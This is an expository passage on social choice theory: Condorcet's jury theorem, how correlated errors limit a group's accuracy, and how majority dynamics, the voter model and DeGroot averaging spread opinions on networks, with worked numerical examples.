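# Information diffusion in social choice theory and in networks of communicating agents

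## When does a group of independent voters find the right answer, and what does a network change?

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' opinions or preferences into a single decision, typically through a voting rule. Its standard examples are elections, juries and committees. The subject goes back at least to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who applied probability to majority decisions in an essay of 1785. For most of the time since, theorists have assumed that voters arrive with their minds made up and never talk to one another. Real voters do talk, and models of diffusion describe how they hear one another's opinions and revise their own, perhaps many times, before they decide. Whether talking helps depends on how well the group would have done without it, which is the older and simpler problem.

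### Compromise and measurement

One purpose of a vote is to settle a conflict of tastes. *Introduction to computational social choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) defines the field as the study of how individual preferences combine into a collective choice. If three flatmates disagree about where to eat, none of them is mistaken, and a good rule is a fair one. With two options, the case for majority rule is then very strong. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives a proof of May's theorem of 1952: with an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always names one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never drops a winning option because it has gained support. To see why, suppose a rule lets the smaller side win when five voters split two against three. Since the rule treats all voters alike and both options alike, it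 must do the same for every such split. Option A then wins with two supporters but loses with three, which violates the last condition.

A group can also vote to find out a fact. Doucette, Tsang and colleagues imagine polling the spectators at a soccer match on whether the ball crossed the line. The objectively correct answer is called the ground truth. Each spectator has a private signal, which is the possibly wrong evidence they get from their own seat before hearing from anyone else. Combining these signals into one answer, called aggregation, is like pooling readings from imperfect instruments.

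If two options are equally plausible before the vote, and voters err independently and are each right with the same probability p, greater than one half, then the option with more votes is more likely to be correct. Suppose three voters vote A, A, B. The probability of these ballots is p²(1 − p) if A is correct and p(1 − p)² if B is correct. The first is p/(1 − p) times the second, so for p = 2/3, Grossi's example, the ballots are twice as likely if A is correct. Each further vote of lead multiplies this ratio by the same factor. Only the size of the lead matters, so a result of 51 to 50 is no better evidence than one person's vote.

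Not every decision has a correct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the existence of correct answers is the central philosophical commitment of this approach, and critics often reject it for political and moral questions. The approach requires only that the correct answer, whatever makes it correct, not depend on how the group decides, which is less than critics sometimes suppose. But it makes sense to ask whether discussion brings a group closer to the correct answer only if there is one, and some questions, such as whether a parliament should spend more on health, depend partly on facts and partly on values.

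### Condorcet's jury theorem

In Condorcet's theorem, an odd number n of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter independently chooses correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half and less than one. If there are at least three voters, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. The majority's chance of being right rises with every two voters added and approaches one as the group grows.

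The majority is right when at least (n + 1)/2 voters are, so the chance is a sum of binomial terms:

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, for h from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of n. Take p = 0.6, people only a little better than a coin. One voter is right with probability 0.60. With three voters, all are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, which makes 0.648. Eleven voters reach about 0.75, and 101 voters about 0.98.

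Adding two voters makes the majority more likely to be right when p is above 1/2. The two can change the result only if the first n voters split by a single vote. If the wrong side leads by one, they correct the result when both are right, which has probability p². If the right side leads by one, they overturn it when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². A one-vote lead is more often right than wrong, by a factor of p/(1 − p), but the two new voters are more likely to both be right than both be wrong by the square of that factor, so the group gains on balance. Grossi's notes give the exact gain as (2p − 1) · C(n, (n + 1)/2) · (p(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2). Going from one voter to three at p = 0.6, the gain is 0.2 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.048, which raises the group's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.648.

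A group is accurate in the limit when its probability of choosing the correct answer approaches one as the group grows. Condorcet's voters are accurate in the limit under majority rule because each is right with probability p above one half, and by the law of large numbers the share of correct votes settles near p. If p is below one half, the same law makes a large group likely to be wrong. At p = 0.4, a majority vote among 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

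Some of Condorcet's conditions are easy to relax, but independence has proved much harder to give up. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews the extensions. Voters may differ in ability, as long as each one's chance of being right exceeds one half by some fixed margin. When there are more than two options and the most popular one wins, each voter need only be more likely, by a fixed margin, to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, so voters can be wrong more often than right. A similar result, known as the "wisdom of crowds", holds for numerical questions. The average of many independent estimates converges on the true value if each estimate is correct in expectation and none varies too much.

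### What goes wrong when errors are shared

Voters are independent here if one voter's mistake does not change the probability that another is mistaken. Two competent independent voters will still often agree, simply because both are right. If one voter's mistake makes another's more likely, the calculation above no longer holds, because it multiplied the voters' probabilities together. In the extreme case where 101 voters always vote alike, their majority is no more accurate than a single voter, and is right with probability 0.60 instead of 0.98.

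A secret ballot among people who have never met does not guarantee the kind of independence the theorem needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes this probabilistic independence from causal independence, where no vote affects another. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witness, and if the witness lied convincingly, they will tend to make the same mistake. Shared concepts, shared methods and a hot courtroom have the same effect.

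In a hypothetical case, the available evidence is sound on nine questions out of ten, and each voter is right on those with probability 0.65. On the tenth, the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability only 0.15. Given the quality of the evidence, the voters err independently. The average voter is right with probability 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.60, as before. But the majority in a large group is nearly always right on the sound questions and nearly always wrong on the misleading one, so its accuracy levels off at 0.90. A group of 101 is already very close to that limit.

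The encyclopedia entry sets out Dietrich and Spiekermann's competence-sensitive jury theorem, which generalises the case. If voters' errors are independent given their shared circumstances, and those circumstances help at least as often as they hinder, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy tends to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. The entry treats Condorcet's conclusion that crowds become infallible as they grow as a reason to doubt the premises behind it. That seems right for juries and electorates, which work from a fixed body of evidence, but less clearly right for groups in which each new member can run a new experiment.

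Correlated errors alone do not make the majority fail in such cases, though. Suppose three-quarters of the questions are hard and the rest are easy, and each voter is right with probability 0.51 on a hard question and 0.87 on an easy one. The average is again 0.60, and the correlation between voters' errors is about 0.1, slightly higher than in the misleading case. Yet the majority in a large enough group gets both kinds of question right, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on either kind.

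### Effective sample size

It helps to have a number for how much evidence a group really holds. The effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted signals that would give an estimate as precise as the group's. The formula comes from the variance of a mean, which Pivato works out on the way to a more general result. Let n signals each have error variance v, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two different signals. The variance of their mean adds up n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and divides by n²:

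variance of the mean = v/n + ((n − 1)/n) · r · v = v · (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The mean of m independent signals has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

A hundred signals with r = 0.1 are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent signals. A thousand are equivalent to 9.9, and the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r = 10. This limit follows from the two parts of the variance formula. The first, v/n, comes from each agent's private errors, which cancel as the group grows. The second tends to r · v, the error the agents share, which averaging cannot remove. With a fixed positive correlation, an average estimate therefore never becomes fully precise.

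Effective sample size measures scatter and does not account for bias, so if every thermometer reads two degrees high, their average will too, however many there are. One also cannot use effective sample size as the number of voters in Condorcet's formula. In the case with the misleading tenth question, the correlation is about 0.09, and the 101 votes are equivalent to just under ten independent ones. A majority of nine or eleven independent voters would be right about 73 to 75 per cent of the time, but the actual majority is right 90 per cent of the time. The majority's accuracy depends on how the shared errors are distributed, which the average correlation does not determine.

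### Adding a network

Shared errors can come from the group's own members as well as from outside. A network consists of agents (the members of the group) and the links between them; an agent's neighbours are those it hears from directly. Links may run one way, as when readers hear a columnist who does not hear them. Given a network, a diffusion model needs only a starting opinion for each agent and an update rule, which turns an agent's own opinion and those of its neighbours into a new opinion. The agents may update all at once or one at a time.

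*Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making* (Grandi, 2022) describes voters on a network who start with private beliefs, then influence one another, and finally vote. Condorcet's theorem covers the case without mutual influence.

Social choice theorists came late to the study of how opinions spread. Since the 1970s probabilists had studied "voter models", in which a random individual adopts the opinion of a random neighbour, and social scientists had studied threshold models, in which people switch once enough of their neighbours disagree with them. In *Opinion Diffusion as Aggregation*, Grandi (2017) complained that this tradition reduced an opinion to a yes or no or to a number between zero and one, and that it was preoccupied with whether everybody ends up agreeing. Social choice theory already had rules for combining whole rankings of candidates or sets of connected judgements,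 and Grandi and colleagues proposed that each agent update its opinion by applying such a rule to its neighbours' opinions. Grandi's survey chapter *Social Choice and Social Networks* appeared in *Trends in Computational Social Choice* (2017), edited by Endriss, but five years later Grandi warned that it already lacked many recent papers. Other researchers started from the search for truth. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka object that the classic literature assumes independent votes, which is unrealistic where social ties make votes correlate.

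Discussion can make each voter more accurate but the group's majority slightly less accurate. If nine voters, each independently right with probability 0.6, vote without talking, their majority is right with probability 0.733. If they first sit at three separate tables of three, and everyone adopts the majority view at their table, each person's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.648. But the nine votes now amount to three independent ones, and the final majority is right with probability 0.716. The group loses accuracy because the final count no longer reflects how divided each table was. A table that began three to nil and one that began two to one both contribute three votes for their majority's view.

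The tables use one round of majority dynamics, the rule by which each agent adopts the opinion held by most of its neighbours. Under other rules the loss takes a different form. In DeGroot averaging, for instance, each agent replaces its estimate with a fixed weighted average of its neighbours' estimates, and if the group settles on a common figure, that figure is a weighted average of the original private signals. An agent's influence weight is its share in that average. If the signals are independent with equal variance v, and the influence weights w₁, …, wₙ sum to one, the final estimate has variance v · Σwᵢ², and so

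effective sample size = 1/Σwᵢ².

With equal weights, this is n. If one agent in a hundred has half of all the influence and the other 99 share the rest equally, it falls to just under 4. It stays below 4 even if 99 million agents share the other half. The private signals are all independent, but the group wastes nearly all of them because it gives one agent too much weight.

### How much correlation a large group can bear

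A network of any interest produces some correlation, so a theorem that demands none has little to say about it. Pivato's paper proves a far more forgiving one. It covers every voting rule that can be written as an average followed by a verdict: turn each ballot into a number or a list of numbers, average them, and read the decision off the result. Majority rule fits this description, as do plurality voting, the Borda count (which gives points for places in a ranking) and the plain averaging of estimates. Such a rule is accurate in the limit under three conditions. Each voter's expected ballot must point to the truth by a clear margin. The variance of the average voter must not grow as fast as the group does. And the average covariance between the errors of different voters must go to zero as the group grows. (For numerical estimates, accuracy in the limit means landing as close to the truth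 as one likes.)

The proof again uses the variance of a mean, which is at most the average individual variance divided by n, plus the average covariance. Both terms now go to zero as n grows. Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of straying at least a given distance from an expected value is at most the variance divided by the squared distance. For voters with p = 0.6, the majority fails only if the share of correct votes strays by 0.1 or more from its expected value. With 101 independent voters, the variance of that share is 0.24/101, so the chance of failure is at most 24 per cent. The true figure is 2 per cent, but the bound shrinks towards zero as voters join. With a fixed correlation of 0.1, the variance never falls below 0.024 and the bound never falls below 2.4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Whether the majority still succeeds then depends on whether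 shared circumstances ever mislead it. Vanishing covariance is therefore sufficient for accuracy in the limit, but not necessary.

The voting rule also has to suit the voters. Suppose jurors vote "guilty" 90 per cent of the time when the defendant is guilty and 70 per cent of the time when the defendant is innocent. A simple majority convicts nearly everyone. With vanishing covariance, a large jury is almost always right if it convicts only when more than 80 per cent of jurors vote "guilty". Pivato proves that a suitable rule of this kind exists whenever there are finitely many possible truths and they lead to clearly distinct expected ballots. Finding the rule requires some knowledge of how the voters err, which the theorem does not supply.

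The average covariance between voters' errors can vanish as a network grows even if people who know each other make strongly correlated errors, because the average runs over all pairs and most pairs in a large society are strangers. Suppose people live in circles of eleven, with errors that correlate at 0.9 inside a circle and not at all between circles. If r is the average correlation over all pairs of n people, then (n − 1)r is always 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the effective sample size is n/10 and grows with the population. A town of 110 is equivalent to 11 independent voters, and a city of 11,000 to 1,100.

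Pivato's results on networks generalize this. If only neighbours' errors correlate, the group still finds the right answer in the limit as long as the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. This condition can hold even if a few people have very many links. It holds when the share of people with k links falls off as 1/k^c, with c greater than two, as it seems to in many social networks. It fails if any two people are linked with the same fixed probability, because the average number of neighbours then grows in proportion to the population. If errors also correlate between friends of friends, the correlation must shrink with distance faster than the number of people at that distance grows. On a tree where each person leads to M others, it must shrink by more than a factor of M at every step. A round of discussion, modelled as weighted averaging, preserves accuracy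 in the limit as long as no voter's total influence on the others exceeds a fixed bound that doesn't depend on the size of the society.

Negative correlation, where one faction's errors offset another's, only helps a group find the right answer. Pivato recalls earlier work by Berg and by Ladha on the Pólya urn, a model of contagion in which each opinion expressed makes the next person more likely to express the same one. In this model, a group is still more reliable than an individual, but its probability of being right does not approach certainty as the group grows.

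The theorem describes what happens as groups grow without bound, so it is of little use for a committee of twelve. For a group of fixed size, the effective sample size is a more useful guide. Pivato also acknowledges weaknesses in the result for large groups. People with systematic biases may not lean towards the truth at all, and then a larger group only makes the wrong answer more certain. The network results also assume that the pattern of links is independent of the opinions passed along them, but people seek out those who already agree with them. If most voters get their news from a handful of outlets, their errors correlate across the whole society, between strangers as much as between friends, so the average covariance does not vanish however sparse the network is.

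## What happens when everyone copies the majority of their neighbours?

The nine voters at their three tables went through a single round of majority dynamics. In a larger network, agents can update for many rounds, all simultaneously adopting the majority opinion among their neighbours, before the whole group takes a majority vote. Each agent starts with the opinion its private signal supports, which is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz (2012), in *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks*, asked when the probability that this vote is correct approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, as it does for Condorcet's independent voters whenever p is above one half. In their model, links run both ways, and agents also count their own opinion where this avoids a tie. Once the private signals are drawn, the process is deterministic.

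The result can depend on when the agents vote. Suppose 100 agents each have a single neighbour, a 101st agent at the centre, and each initial opinion is right with probability p = 0.6. In the first round, the 100 copy the centre, while the centre adopts the majority view among all 101 initial opinions. A vote at this point gives the centre's original opinion, which is right with probability 0.60. In the second round, the 100 copy the centre again and so adopt the initial majority view, which is right with probability 0.98, while the centre copies them and returns to its original opinion. The accuracy of the vote therefore alternates between 0.60 and 0.98 for ever.

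On any finite network, the opinions eventually settle into a cycle of at most two rounds. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in their survey *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, give a short proof of this result, which is due to Goles and Olivos. The proof counts, for every agent, the neighbours whose current opinion differs from the one the agent is about to adopt, and adds up these counts. By adopting the majority view, an agent disagrees with as few of its neighbours' current opinions as possible. If it went back to its opinion from the previous round instead, it would disagree with at least as many, and with strictly more if that opinion differs from the majority view. Because links run both ways, the total for those older opinions is exactly the previous round's count. The count therefore falls every round unless all agents return to the opinions they held two rounds earlier. Since the count is a whole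 number and can't go below zero, it must eventually stop falling, and from then on every agent repeats its opinion from two rounds earlier.

### Networks in which many agents share each position

Mossel and colleagues' main theorem depends on the symmetry of the network. Two agents have the same social type if some rearrangement of the agents puts one in the other's place and leaves the pattern of links unchanged. On a ring, all agents have the same type. In the example above, the 100 outer agents share one type and the centre has its own.

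Let m be the number of agents in the smallest social type, and let δ = 2p − 1, the expected lead of the correct option as a share of the group. The theorem states that

probability of a correct vote ≥ 1 − C · exp(−C · δ · log m / log(1/δ)),

where C is a positive constant that is the same for all networks and for any number of rounds. If every social type grows without bound, the vote is accurate in the limit. This covers the separate tables of three: all seats are interchangeable, so with enough tables the vote is almost certainly right.

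The guarantee is weak for groups of realistic size. The bound on the probability of error is C · m^(−Cδ/log(1/δ)), a power of m. At p = 0.6 the exponent is about −0.12 C. If C were 1, halving the bound would take about 265 times as many agents, whereas for independent voters the probability of error falls exponentially with the size of the group. However, the theorem holds for any update rule and any final vote that treat the options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. For instance, agents may trust some friends more than others, and the final vote may work like an electoral college. A version with a different constant covers more than two options.

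The proof treats the whole process, discussion and vote together, as one large voting rule that turns n initial opinions into a result. An agent is pivotal if switching its initial opinion would change that result. Let q be the probability that the result is correct. At p = 1/2 the signals carry no information and the rule treats both options alike, so q = 1/2. Russo's formula, a standard result in probability, describes what happens as p rises:

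dq/dp = the sum, over all agents, of the probability of being pivotal.

So q rises quickly if this sum is large. A theorem of Talagrand's guarantees a large sum when each agent is unlikely to be pivotal. If no agent is pivotal with probability above ε, the sum is at least K · log(1/ε) · q(1 − q), where K is a positive constant as long as p stays away from zero and one.

By symmetry, agents of the same type are pivotal with the same probability. If ε is the highest such probability in the network, at least m agents share it, so the sum is at least mε. If ε is at least (log m)/m, the sum is at least log m. If ε is smaller, log(1/ε) is of order log m or more, and Talagrand's theorem applies. Either way, q rises at a rate of at least some constant times (log m)(1 − q) as p increases. Integrating from one half up to p shows that the probability of error, 1 − q, shrinks like a power of m. In a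 large group, q jumps from near zero to near one as p passes one half, which mathematicians call a sharp threshold.

Mossel and colleagues prove that one cannot simply drop the condition that every social type grows, but they go too far in calling it necessary. If a huge ring gains one agent without any neighbours, that agent is the only member of its type, so m = 1, yet its single vote does no harm. Large random networks typically have no symmetry, so every agent is its own type and the theorem guarantees nothing, even where majority dynamics works very well.

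### Three hubs and many cliques

Their counterexample is easiest to follow at p = 2/3. Three agents serve as hubs, with no links among themselves. All the others belong to cliques of four, whose members are all linked to one another and to the three hubs, but to nobody in other cliques. Clique members also count themselves, so each of them tallies seven opinions: three from the hubs and four from the clique. (Two further agents prevent ties and have no noticeable effect.)

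All three hubs start out wrong with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. If they do, even one wrong member in a clique gives the wrong option a majority of at least four to three. All four members use the same tally, so they all turn wrong. A clique starts with at least one wrong member with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 65/81, so in this case about 80 per cent of cliques in a large group are wrong after one round.

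In the first round the hubs switch to the correct option, because they respond to the initial opinions of the clique members, two-thirds of whom are right. After that round each clique is unanimous, and its four opinions outnumber the three hubs, so no clique changes again whatever the hubs do. In the second round the hubs respond to a population that is 80 per cent wrong and switch back to the wrong option permanently.

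| Round | Hubs | About 80% of cliques | About 20% of cliques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | all wrong | at least one member wrong | all members right |
| 1 | all right | all members wrong | all members right |
| 2 and later | all wrong | all members wrong | all members right |

If all three hubs start wrong, a vote after any number of rounds gives the wrong answer. If only two hubs start wrong, a clique turns wrong when at least two of its members also start wrong. This has probability 33/81, or about 41 per cent, so most cliques end up right. As more cliques join, the group's accuracy therefore tends to 26/27, about 96 per cent. Without discussion, a vote among 101 such agents would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Each hub is pivotal whenever the other two are wrong, which has probability 1/9 in a group of any large size, so Talagrand's theorem no longer implies that the sum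 in the proof grows.

The damage is much greater if the agents are less accurate. On the same network at p = 0.6, two wrong hubs are enough to make the final vote wrong in a large group, because the probability that at least two of four clique members start wrong is now 52 per cent. The final vote then follows the majority of the three hubs, which is right with probability 0.648, so a million agents do no better than three. Mossel and colleagues' general construction uses 1/(1 − p) hubs, and it fails extremely rarely when agents are accurate. At p = 0.9, all ten hubs start wrong once in ten billion cases.

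Mossel and colleagues prove that under majority dynamics, when p is above one half, any given agent is right with probability at least p, in any network and after any number of rounds. The same is true of the final vote. This is because the sum in Russo's formula is always at least q(1 − q)/(p(1 − p)). If q ever fell to p, it would be rising at least as fast as p, so it could not drop below it. When agents around a single centre vote after an odd number of rounds, they are right with probability exactly p.

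### How few agents can control a network?

In the hubs-and-cliques network, the hubs win only because many clique members are wrong as well. *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size* (Berger 2018, first published in 2001) constructs, for any number n, a network of more than n agents in which 18 agents who start with the same opinion convert all the others, even if all the others start with the opposite opinion.

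Berger starts with a network of 46 agents and copies 27 of them as many times as desired, keeping the 18 and one other agent single. All copies of an agent behave identically, so he can follow a network of any size in one table of opinions. After two rounds the 18 all hold their original opinion again, and some other agents now hold it too. Extra support never hurts an opinion under majority rule, so the agents who hold it in any round still hold it two rounds later. Their number grows until round 20, when everybody agrees. Agents in this network keep their current opinion in a tie. A modified network with 36 controlling agents works under any rule for ties.

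This hardly matters as a source of accidental error, because at p = 0.6 all 18 agents start out wrong with probability 0.4¹⁸, about seven in a hundred million. The danger is greater if somebody can choose whom to deceive, since misleading those 18 at the outset would settle the opinion of millions. Agents are harder to convert when they require a larger majority. Berger shows that if agents adopt the controlling set's opinion only when well over three-quarters of their neighbours hold it, and otherwise hold the opposite one, a set of k agents can convert only networks of fewer than k² agents.

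Random networks seem far less vulnerable than designed ones, because even a well-placed minority has to be nearly half the group to win everyone over within a few rounds. In *Minority Takeover in Majority Dynamics*, Jankola, Behrens and colleagues (2025) studied large random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. They used methods from statistical physics, which give estimates rather than proofs, to find the smallest minority that could succeed if its members were in the best positions. With four neighbours each, it is about 49 per cent of the agents for three rounds and 46 per cent for four. With nine neighbours and three rounds, it is about 45 per cent. They also wrote an algorithm that finds winning minorities on specific networks with four or more neighbours per agent, though these minorities are slightly larger than the estimates.

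The examples with hubs and with Berger's 18 agents both require some agents to have more and more neighbours as the group grows. If the number of rounds and the maximum number of neighbours are both fixed, each private signal can affect only a limited number of final opinions, so the share of correct votes in a large group is close to its expected value. That value is at least p, so the vote is accurate in the limit, with or without symmetry. This follows from two facts that Mossel and colleagues use in their proofs, and is consistent with Pivato's finding that correlation between neighbours does little harm if most pairs of agents are far apart.

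### Rings, expanders and unanimity

On a ring, where agents count themselves and one neighbour on either side, one can work out the final opinions by hand. Two adjacent agents who agree form a majority in each other's count and never change again. Between such pairs lie stretches of alternating opinions, which the pairs at the two ends gradually take over. An agent therefore ends up with the opinion of the nearest agreeing pair. From this rule Mossel and colleagues derive the share of agents who are right in the end, for a very large ring:

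(2p² − p³)/(1 − p + p²).

At p = 0.6 this is 0.504/0.76, or about 0.66. Most of the gain comes in the first round, when each agent takes the majority of three independent opinions and its accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.648. The ring then changes little as it settles into blocks of right and wrong agents, with about a third of the population permanently wrong. A majority vote is still accurate in the limit of a large population, as it was before any discussion.

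Unanimity requires a network without isolated pockets of this kind. In an expander, any two large sets of agents have about as many links between them as expected if links were random. Suppose there are n agents, each with d neighbours. Let λ be the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a one for each linked pair and a zero for every other pair. For any sets A and B, the number of links between them differs from |A||B|d/n by at most λ√(|A||B|). The links are spread more evenly when λ is smaller relative to d.

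Mossel and colleagues prove that the probability that everyone eventually adopts the correct opinion approaches one as the group grows, if two conditions hold. First, λ/d is at most 3/16. Second, each agent's probability of being right exceeds its probability of being wrong by at least c/√d, where c is a constant. The second condition reflects sampling error. An agent with d neighbours sees a random sample of d opinions, and one side's lead, as a fraction of the sample, fluctuates by about 1/√d. If the bias towards the correct opinion is well above this, most agents have a correct majority among their neighbours from the start.

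From then on, the correct majority spreads until every agent is right. Suppose the correct side leads by a share α of the group. An agent who is wrong in the next round must have more neighbours on the wrong side than on the right side, even though the wrong side is smaller. In an expander, this can be true of at most a share 2λ²/(α²d²) of the agents, so a lead of 4λ/d leaves at most one agent in eight wrong. Since opinions eventually repeat every two rounds, at most a quarter of the agents can be wrong in at least one of the two rounds of the final cycle. If there were any such agents, at least one of them would have most of its neighbours among those who are always right. It would then always be right too, a contradiction.

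These conditions require a fair number of neighbours. On a random network λ is close to 2√(d − 1), so λ/d falls below 3/16 at about 113 neighbours. With p = 0.6, an agent with 113 neighbours sees a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time, and one round produces a larger lead than the proof needs. Sparse random networks behave more like the ring. Jankola and colleagues report that when each agent has four neighbours and opinions are placed at random, the group reaches unanimity only if one side starts with about 73 per cent, so disagreement persists at 60 per cent.

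Unanimity is poor evidence that the agents knew anything, because copying the majority can produce it from random opinions. Goel and Sah (2026), in *Majority Dynamics on Sparse Random Graphs*, studied agents whose initial opinions are coin tosses, on networks where each pair of agents is linked with the same probability. In a group of N agents, one side typically starts ahead by about √N by chance. Each round then multiplies the lead by roughly the square root of the average number of neighbours. In a group of a million with 100 neighbours each, a lead of about 1,000 grows to about 10,000 after one round and 100,000 after two, and soon the whole group agrees. Goel and Sah prove that such groups reach full unanimity, with probability approaching one, if the average number of neighbours is at least N^ε for some fixed ε above zero. The number of rounds depends on ε but not on N. This confirms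 most of a conjecture by Benjamini and colleagues, who predicted near-unanimity whenever the average number of neighbours grows without bound.

On these networks, majority dynamics works much as if the agents counted their initial opinions and all adopted the majority view. If each agent's initial opinion is right 60 per cent of the time, a large group will almost certainly agree on the truth, because the initial majority was almost certainly right. If the initial opinions are no better than chance, the agents will still all agree, but they will be wrong half the time.

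### Copying one neighbour at random

In the voter model, an agent copies one randomly chosen neighbour rather than consulting all of them. If agents sometimes keep their own opinion, every finite connected network still ends in full agreement. Mossel and Tamuz show that, for any such network and any number of agents, the agreed opinion is correct with probability exactly p, the probability that each agent is right at the start. For example, if a million agents each start with a 60 per cent chance of being right, they will all settle on the wrong opinion in 40 per cent of cases.

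A link to DeGroot averaging explains this. If the two options are written as 0 and 1, the probability that an agent in the voter model holds opinion 1 in a given round equals its estimate in that round under averaging with the same weights. The probability that the group ends on opinion 1 is therefore the sum of the influence weights of the agents who started with it. Averaging produces this sum as the group's final estimate, so anyone can see whether it is above or below one half, whereas the voter model settles on opinion 1 at random with that probability. If 61 of 101 equally connected agents start out right, a majority count identifies the correct answer with certainty, but the voter model reaches it with a probability of only 61/101.

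When some agents have more neighbours than others, an opinion's chance of being adopted by everyone depends on which agents hold it at the start, as well as how many. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) derives this chance from the share of agents holding the opinion, with each agent weighted by its number of neighbours. The expected value of this weighted share stays constant during the process, so the opinion's chance equals its initial weighted share. Well-connected agents count for more because agents with few neighbours change their opinions more often. If a central agent is the only neighbour of 100 others, it has half the total weight. When it starts out wrong and the other 100 start out right, the group ends up wrong half the time.

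Agents who communicate in pairs can avoid this loss and reliably find the initial majority if each has one extra bit of memory. Mossel and Tamuz describe a variant in which agents use this bit to remember whether their opinion is strong or weak, and all opinions start out strong. When two agents with strong, opposite opinions meet, both opinions become weak. A weak agent who meets a strong opponent switches sides. Two opposed weak agents settle on one opinion by a coin toss. Agents also swap places at random, so that opinions travel around the network. Each meeting between strong opponents removes one strong supporter from each side, so the difference between the numbers of strong supporters never changes. The side with more supporters at the start is therefore left with the only strong opinions and eventually converts everyone.

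Braha and de Aguiar (2025) nevertheless use the voter model to extend Condorcet's theorem in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*. Their group contains n free voters, α "zealots" who always support the correct option, and β zealots who always support the wrong one, with α greater than β. At each step, a randomly chosen free voter either keeps its opinion or copies that of another random member of the group, free voter or zealot. After many steps, the free voters take a majority vote.

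The theorem concerns a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Braha and de Aguiar describe the free voters as receiving informative private signals, but these voters' initial opinions don't affect the long-run distribution of votes, so all the information in the model comes from the zealots.

The zealots prevent the group from ever settling, so the share of free voters who are right keeps fluctuating. As n grows, the distribution of this share approaches a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to v^(α−1) · (1 − v)^(β−1) for a share v. The majority is right when the share exceeds one half, so

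limiting accuracy = 1 − I(α, β),

where I(α, β) is the probability that a variable with this distribution falls below one half. Take three zealots for the truth and two against. The density is then 12v²(1 − v), and its integral from one half to one is 11/16, or about 0.69. A single free voter is right with probability α/(α + β) = 0.60. Braha and de Aguiar prove that the majority of a large group always beats the single voter in this way, and they conclude that social interaction amplifies weak signals.

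This gain is smaller than the gain from an independent majority vote. If the free voters ignored one another and each copied a randomly chosen zealot, each would still be right with probability 0.60, but independently, so by Condorcet's theorem the probability that their majority was right would approach 1 as the group grew. Braha and de Aguiar note this near the end of their paper. Copying one another thus lowers the accuracy of a large group from nearly 1 to 0.69. Polling the five zealots would also give the right answer, since three of them are right by assumption. The correlation between any two free voters is 1/(α + β + 1), here 1/6, so even a million of them have an effective sample size of no more than six. The group's accuracy approaches 1 only if the number of zealots grows as well. With 30 zealots who are right and 20 who are wrong, the limiting accuracy is about 92 per cent, and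 with 300 and 200 it is practically 100.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), a follow-up paper, focuses on this comparison and describes the shortfall as an aggregation failure. It also allows free voters to do the opposite of what they see with some fixed probability. Any nonzero probability drives the accuracy of both the individual and the majority to one half as the group grows, because the free voters' reactions to one another outweigh the influence of the few zealots. With three zealots against two, 101 free voters and a 5% chance of doing the opposite, a single voter's accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.53.

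Braha and de Aguiar then simulated the model on networks where free voters copy only the zealots and their own neighbours. The majority was less accurate on networks with a few highly connected hubs than on random networks, because many voters copied the same hubs and their votes became more correlated. It was more accurate on rings than on random networks, because influence travels slowly around a ring and distant voters stay nearly independent. On every type of network they tried, after discussion the majority was more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than a majority of voters who had listened only to the zealots.

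## When does repeated averaging of neighbours' estimates reach the truth?

Under majority dynamics, an agent tells its neighbours which side it is on but not how close its own count was. In DeGroot averaging, agents exchange numbers, such as estimates of a quantity or probabilities, and each adopts a weighted average of the numbers it receives. The rule is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. The sociologist John French had described the same model earlier, as Grabisch and Rusinowska (2020) point out in *A Survey on Nonstrategic Models of Opinion Dynamics*.

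### The rule and the influence weights

Write everyone's estimates in round t as a column p(t), and the weights as a matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. Each row of T sums to one. Then

p(t) = T · p(t − 1), and therefore p(t) = Tᵗ · p(0).

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) includes a three-agent network whose updates can be calculated by hand. Agent A gives equal weight to B and C, B copies A, and C copies B, so the rows of T are (0, ½, ½), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Suppose A, B and C start with estimates of 10, 20 and 40.

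| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 20.6 | 19.4 |

All three approach 20, although the plain average of their first estimates is 23.3.

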